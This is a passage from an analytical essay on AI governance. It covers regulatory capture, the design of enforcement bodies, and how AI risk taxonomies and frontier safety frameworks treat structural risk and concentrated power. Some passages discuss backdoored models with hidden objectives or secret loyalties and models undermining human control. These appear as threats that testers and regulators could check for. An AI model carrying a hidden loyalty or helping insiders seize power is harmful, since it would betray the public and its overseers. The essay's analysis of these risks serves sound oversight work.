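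An American law would not bind China, and Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models, two generations would reduce that lead by six months. The actual reduction should be smaller, because other research would continue during the wait, but the calculation explains why he combines domestic limits with tighter export controls and talks with China. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than mutual inspection.

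### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models can't. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, and one with $100 million would spend half. The rule would then favour large companies in the same way that high development costs do.

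The strength of this objection depends on who has to comply. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The company with $100 million in revenue would normally be exempt. But when Anthropic drafted a bill in the autumn, Sacks wrote that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. A fixed limit on computing does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, so legislators would need to keep the financial test or update the limit. Exempting small developers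 also has a drawback, since people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Rules can also help a leading company without excluding anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. A waiting period could slow the leader more than its rivals, because the company with the best model loses the most by not using it. In the earlier example, AI made the leader's research 50% faster and its rival's 25% faster, so the gap grew by three months a year. If the leader had to spend three months of that year using an older model that gave only a 25% boost, the gap would grow by 2.25 months. The rival loses this benefit if it has to wait just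 as long for a model that merely catches up.

Sacks himself would have worried companies slow down voluntarily and product liability discipline them, without a system of government approval (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This would create no new agency for companies to capture. But competition makes voluntary restraint difficult, and liability works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

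### Limiting the enforcer

Dividing the power to stop a training run among several bodies would make it harder to abuse, but the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose three independent bodies each have an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one:

| Votes needed to stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
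| Any two | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three votes works well here because a president or company would have to win over two bodies to control the outcome. This helps less if all three bodies rely on the same tests or answer to the same person.

The American proposals differ on this point. Amodei wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, so state regulators and courts would remain as separate checks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a blueprint, issued by a frontier developer in June, that would write several state laws into federal law, prevent states from adding their own, and strengthen a single federal evaluator. Sanders's bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). One rulebook is cheaper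 to follow, which matters if Sacks is right about fixed costs, but a company or president who wanted to control enforcement would have fewer people to win over.

A narrow mandate limits what an enforcer can do even if somebody captures it. Anthropic's June framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Even so, Parekh thinks the November plan comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run without showing that harm was imminent. The government already has some power of this kind. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). A new law would narrow official discretion only if it also limited the use of these older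 powers.

Expiry dates would force legislators to decide again whether an agency still needs its powers. But companies could lobby to let a rule lapse just as their models became more dangerous. Legislators could let the power to block training expire while keeping the duty to report incidents. Representative Ro Khanna's bill would instead ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban would end on a condition rather than a date, but somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

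Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would publish regular risk reports and independent evaluators would publish reviews of them. Outsiders would also need to check the agency. The agency could publish each decision to block or approve a model, with its reasons, and temporarily withhold any details that would help an attacker. As with the tax inspections, outsiders could detect favouritism only by comparing all the decisions.

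## What later risk lists and safety plans did with the scheme

Outsiders can look for favouritism in a regulator's decisions, but someone first has to decide that concentrated power is a risk worth checking for. Lists of AI risks influence that decision because companies and governments use them to choose what to test and who to put in charge. Researchers have published dozens of these lists since 2019. Many include a third category besides accidents and misuse, but that alone doesn't show that their makers had read Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

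### Who took up the article

Dafoe did a lot to spread the idea. His 2020 essay set out a programme for the new field of AI governance, and in it he asked people to look at structure as well as accidents and misuse. Bullock, Chen and colleagues later opened *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* with an overview by Dafoe, followed by a chapter by Whittlestone and Clarke, who had also written the post clarifying structural risk.

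In the handbook, Dafoe sorts extreme risks into four clusters:

- inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism;
- war between great powers;
- the problems of controlling AI and of controlling powerful institutions;
- the erosion of values by competition.

He cites the 2019 article in the last cluster, where "structural risk" refers to rivals cutting corners on safety. Totalitarian rule, made more durable by surveillance and autonomous weapons, is in the first cluster, and military coups are in the third. So even one of the article's authors divided concentrated power among several headings and used the structural label for competition.

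The idea also reached students through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that made Dafoe's 2020 essay core reading and asked participants how worried they were about misuse, structural and accident risk. Dafoe's "accident" category includes AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, so the course notes included a caution that deliberate misbehaviour by an AI system is quite different from an ordinary accident. The syllabus for a related course, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, omits the 2019 article but includes other work by each of its authors. It devotes one week to non-proliferation and another to international agreements, so its students still studied competition between states.

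Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists accident, misuse and structural risks among the risks that AI can cause or make worse. His footnotes cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for accidents, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for misuse and the 2019 article for structure. The paper is about Article 9 of the Act, then a draft EU law, under which providers of high-risk AI systems would have to identify the risks that remained after they met the law's other requirements and reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Because this duty applies to each provider separately, a company could use it to find faults in its own product but not to remove the pressure on its rivals.

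Other papers that cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article use the idea of structural risk in different ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* credits them with introducing structural risk alongside accident and misuse. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses structure more as a perspective. It argues that when people misuse AI tools while reasoning under uncertainty, interactions with the surrounding society can magnify the misuse until it endangers society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the article in the passage that leaves structural risks out of scope.

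Much of this influence stayed within a small circle. Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had directed, and Dafoe also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper. The citations show that the article gave one group of researchers a shared vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence that it changed how the wider field thinks.

### From "structural" to "systemic"

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) appeared nine months after the article and uses very similar language. It describes harms that come from the way AI and society shape each other, rather than from accidents or malicious use. It calls for a "structural approach" to complement policies aimed at individual actors, and suggests learning from finance and medical research. But its term for the harms is "systemic risks", which is now more common in official documents.

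The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most prominent example. Its third category, systemic risk, resembles the 2019 one because it also covers harms that require neither a malicious user nor a faulty system. This doesn't show that the report borrowed from the 2019 scheme. Financial regulators were using the term "systemic risk" long before 2019, and anyone who lists misuse and malfunctions will soon notice harms that are neither. Dafoe reviewed the report informally, but so did more than 60 other people.

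The two categories also cover different cases, because Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks by the widespread deployment of AI, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in incentives. If a company sold a companion app to a hundred million people and many of them stopped seeing their friends, this would be a systemic risk because of its scale, even if the company had no rivals. If two laboratories raced to finish a model that neither had released, the race might be very dangerous, but it wouldn't be a systemic risk under Bengio and colleagues' definition because nobody had deployed anything widely.

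Bengio and colleagues do discuss that kind of pressure, but as a reason risks are hard to manage. They explain that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. This is close to treating structure as a perspective, although they don't use the word. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does something similar by listing races between developers as a "risk amplifier" that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic harm all more likely. It also lists accidents as an amplifier, so it treats one of the two original categories as a background condition.

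EU law gives "systemic risk" yet another meaning, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use, but under EU law it could be a systemic risk. A company can therefore have a systemic risk department and still employ nobody to think about competition or political power.

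### Where the lists put concentrated power

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from published classifications of AI risk in a database, *The AI Risk Repository*, and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They put "power centralization" under socioeconomic and environmental harms. It covers the concentration of power and resources in particular groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. Malicious surveillance is in a different domain, with disinformation and other deliberate misuse.

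Other schemes classify concentrated power differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* files it under malicious use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it among the systemic risks that accumulate gradually, along with mass unemployment and the locking in of present-day values. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a section on market concentration under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition has only labour markets and human autonomy under that heading.

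Two more recent documents come from people closer to decisions about AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In January 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". One section covers the misuse of AI to seize power, and another discusses the political influence of extreme wealth.

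| Scheme | Where it puts concentrated power | What it mainly has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) | Malicious use | People in power using AI to entrench themselves |
| Slattery and colleagues | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Owners of AI gaining power and resources |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Systemic risks | A few companies dominating the market |
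| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 edition | No section of its own | Covert influence through tampering, in a passage on cyberattacks |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) | Systemic risks | Fewer actors controlling AI capabilities |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Not among the four named risks | Developers may still identify it as a further risk |
| Amodei's essay (2026) | Misuse for seizing power, and economic disruption | Coercion by states or companies, and great wealth |

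The schemes disagree largely because they are about different kinds of power. Malicious use suits a ruler who hunts down opponents, while a systemic category better suits a company that dominates a market through lower costs. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, so an executive who plots to take over a government would fit poorly there. Amodei's essay avoids this problem by separating coercion from economic influence. Any scheme with a single heading for concentrated power has to group a coup with a monopoly or leave one of them out.

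The heading a risk is placed under can affect survey results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, used the repository's definitions for its 24 risks. An expert worried about a dictator's surveillance could have counted it under malicious actors, centralised power, or both. The average of 18% for catastrophic harm from centralised power therefore can't be read as the experts' estimate for all three forms of concentrated power together.

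The omission from the 2026 international report is more surprising, because its writers knew about the subject. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on coups with Lukas Finnveden, were in the writing group, and so was Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, even includes concentration of power in a foreword as one of the challenges the report reviews.

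Bengio and colleagues come closest to the subject in a short box about attacks on AI systems. Someone who tampers with a model during development might give it a hidden objective, and some researchers fear that a small group could use this to gain covert influence. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody has established whether this would work in practice, and that other researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. In the section on labour markets, they also discuss how AI could shift earnings from workers to shareholders. Neither passage covers what a government might do to its own citizens.

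Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm for the same reason. This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously justify leaving out concentrated power, since the coups that Forethought describes would depend on frontier capabilities.

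### How often the lists mention it

By March 2025, the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Power centralisation accounted for 4% of the risks and appeared in 41% of the documents, while competitive dynamics accounted for 1% and appeared in 21%. Some other subdomains are useful for comparison:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% |
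| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 6% | 51% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Power centralisation | 4% | 41% |
| Governance failure | 4% | 30% |
| Risks from multiple AI agents | 3% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

The share of documents that mention a risk is a better guide to whether people have noticed it than its share of all entries. Suppose ten lists each have ten entries, one of them about power, so that power makes up 10% of all entries. If one list splits its technical failures more finely and gains 100 entries, the share for power falls to 5%, although every list still includes it. By share of documents, power centralisation ties for seventh among the 24 subdomains. The average document covered only eight subdomains, and none covered more than 19.

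So the people who write risk lists haven't overlooked concentrated power. They mention competition about half as often as concentrated power, even though competition was the article's main concern. Slattery and colleagues call competitive dynamics relatively underexplored. This could mean few people worry about races, but an author who lists unsafe weapons and rushed models may think the race that produced them needs no separate entry.

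The repository also classifies each risk by whether somebody intends the outcome. Slattery and colleagues recorded 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The original documents didn't make the intent clear for the other 31%, so these risks can't be sorted into accidents and misuse by intent without adding to the original descriptions. They aren't necessarily structural, because an unclear description doesn't show that the cause lies in incentives.

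News coverage gives a different picture. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find English-language articles about AI's effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and summarise the negative effects they described. It identified 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks were the largest of the six categories, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental risks.

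The "societal" category is too broad to show how much of the coverage was about competition or power. The sample was also limited to the roughly 26% of selected articles that could be retrieved, as many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The researchers tested the model's first step, finding articles that described an effect, on 300 articles that one of them had labelled by hand. It did fairly well, with average precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.83. (Precision falls when the model includes articles it shouldn't, and recall falls when it misses articles it should include.) The ranking still suggests that journalists write much more about AI's effects on society than about existential danger, but it doesn't measure which is more harmful.

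### What companies and governments check for

A risk can appear on many lists without anyone being responsible for it. The most important documents here are the frontier safety frameworks, in which AI companies describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

These frameworks mostly work by testing what a model can do. The company chooses some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI had tracked persuasion too, but decided to handle it through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework does include harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and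 models that might undermine human control. Neither framework has a threshold for concentrated power.

Some of these tests are still relevant to concentrated power. A test for automated AI research, for example, would also give warning that the leading company might pull far ahead of its rivals. But the usual response to a worrying result is better security against theft, which keeps the model from criminals and foreign spies and also protects the company's lead. It does much less to restrain executives who already have access.

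Companies have dealt with concentrated power more directly in other documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse as a soldier or an official might, like the 20 officials in the earlier example.

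This could be a safeguard, but it depends on whether the training works, and a company can train a different model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and says that some specialised models may not fit it. An executive planning a coup would presumably prefer a specialised model. A commitment about how a model should behave also differs from a framework that specifies a test, a threshold and a consequence.

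Governments have begun to assess structural risks, though not always the ones Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how ready countries were to govern AI as of August 2026, and has a category called "Social Cognition and Structural Risks". The indicators it links to this category include clear boundaries of responsibility, public participation, AI literacy and the sharing of knowledge. A country could do well on these four while every ministry relied on one AI supplier. The assessment describes misuse, unreliable information and failures of critical systems as already evident, but fewer than 40% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for the testing and auditing that those risks require.

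*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closer to monitoring a structural risk directly. It adopts the four headings of the Google DeepMind paper. One of the structural dangers is a run on a bank caused by AI agents, which would work much like the earlier example of the twenty trading programs. If most customers' agents run on similar models, one bad headline could lead them all to withdraw money at once, and testing the agents one at a time might not reveal the danger.

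Stein therefore looked at what agents can do across the whole economy. He collected 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data, analyse it or take actions such as sending email and making payments. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tool use that involved actions rose from 27% to 65%. Tools for financial transactions were growing quickly, and Stein trialled the monitoring method with Britain's financial authorities. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool, or for what. Stein also considers the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical so far. But a regulator could use figures like these to notice a growing danger that no developer would find by testing its own model.

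### Why so few plans cover concentrated power

One possible explanation is that "structural risk" became a category for whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The Google DeepMind paper supports this, since its section on structural risks covers locked-in dictatorships alongside AI companions that distract people from real relationships and AI workers that leave people with less sense of achievement. Clarke and Whittlestone had warned that a category of structural risk would have vague boundaries. No single team could deal with both loneliness and dictatorship, which makes it easy for a manager to leave the whole category unassigned.

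The label can't be the main explanation, though. In 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gave concentrated power a better heading by putting it under malicious use, next to biological weapons. Companies went on to test their models for help with biological weapons, but they still set no threshold for concentrated power.

Another explanation is that developers can test models but not institutions. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) finds that classifications of AI risk commonly separate technical from non-technical risks, and safety teams consist largely of engineers. They can ask a model thousands of questions about viruses overnight. They have no similar way to find out whether a court would stand up to a president, or whether a market will still have four suppliers in ten years.

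This probably explains a good deal, especially for market dominance, but safety plans do sometimes cover risks that are hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues write that manipulation is hard to define and that tests can overstate or understate a model's power to persuade, yet the EU code requires developers to assess manipulation. Parts of the problem of concentrated power are no harder to examine. Testers could ask a model to help plan a coup in many small steps, look for signs of a secret loyalty, or check the records of who used an unrestricted version and for what. Forethought has recommended work of this kind, so these risks aren't left out for lack of ideas either.

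Self-interest could explain why companies leave even these parts out. Allaham and colleagues describe a concern among researchers that companies assess the risks that are relatively easy to address and neglect others. A company that tests for biological weapons is looking for dangerous customers, but testing for a seizure of power by insiders would mean investigating the people who approve its safety framework. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from incentives, and the charter and the constitution count somewhat against it because they show that both companies were willing to raise the issue in public.

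Political sensitivity might matter more for documents that governments sponsor, though there is little evidence that it affected the 2026 international report. The report's advisory panel included nominees from China and Saudi Arabia as well as from democracies, and they would presumably find it easier to agree on labour markets than on authoritarian rule. But the panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and a government minister mentioned concentration of power in the foreword.

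It's also possible that other institutions are better placed to act. Competition authorities already investigate dominant companies, and the 2026 proposals to slow down dealt with the race between developers more directly than any company's framework had. A gap in the safety frameworks may not matter much for those problems.

That explanation doesn't work for abuse by a developer's own leaders. Competition authorities don't normally inspect models for hidden loyalties, and the companies write their own safety frameworks. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company could be well positioned to notice such abuse, but they would need instructions to look for it. A seizure of power by a company's leaders isn't one of the four dangers in Anthropic's June framework.
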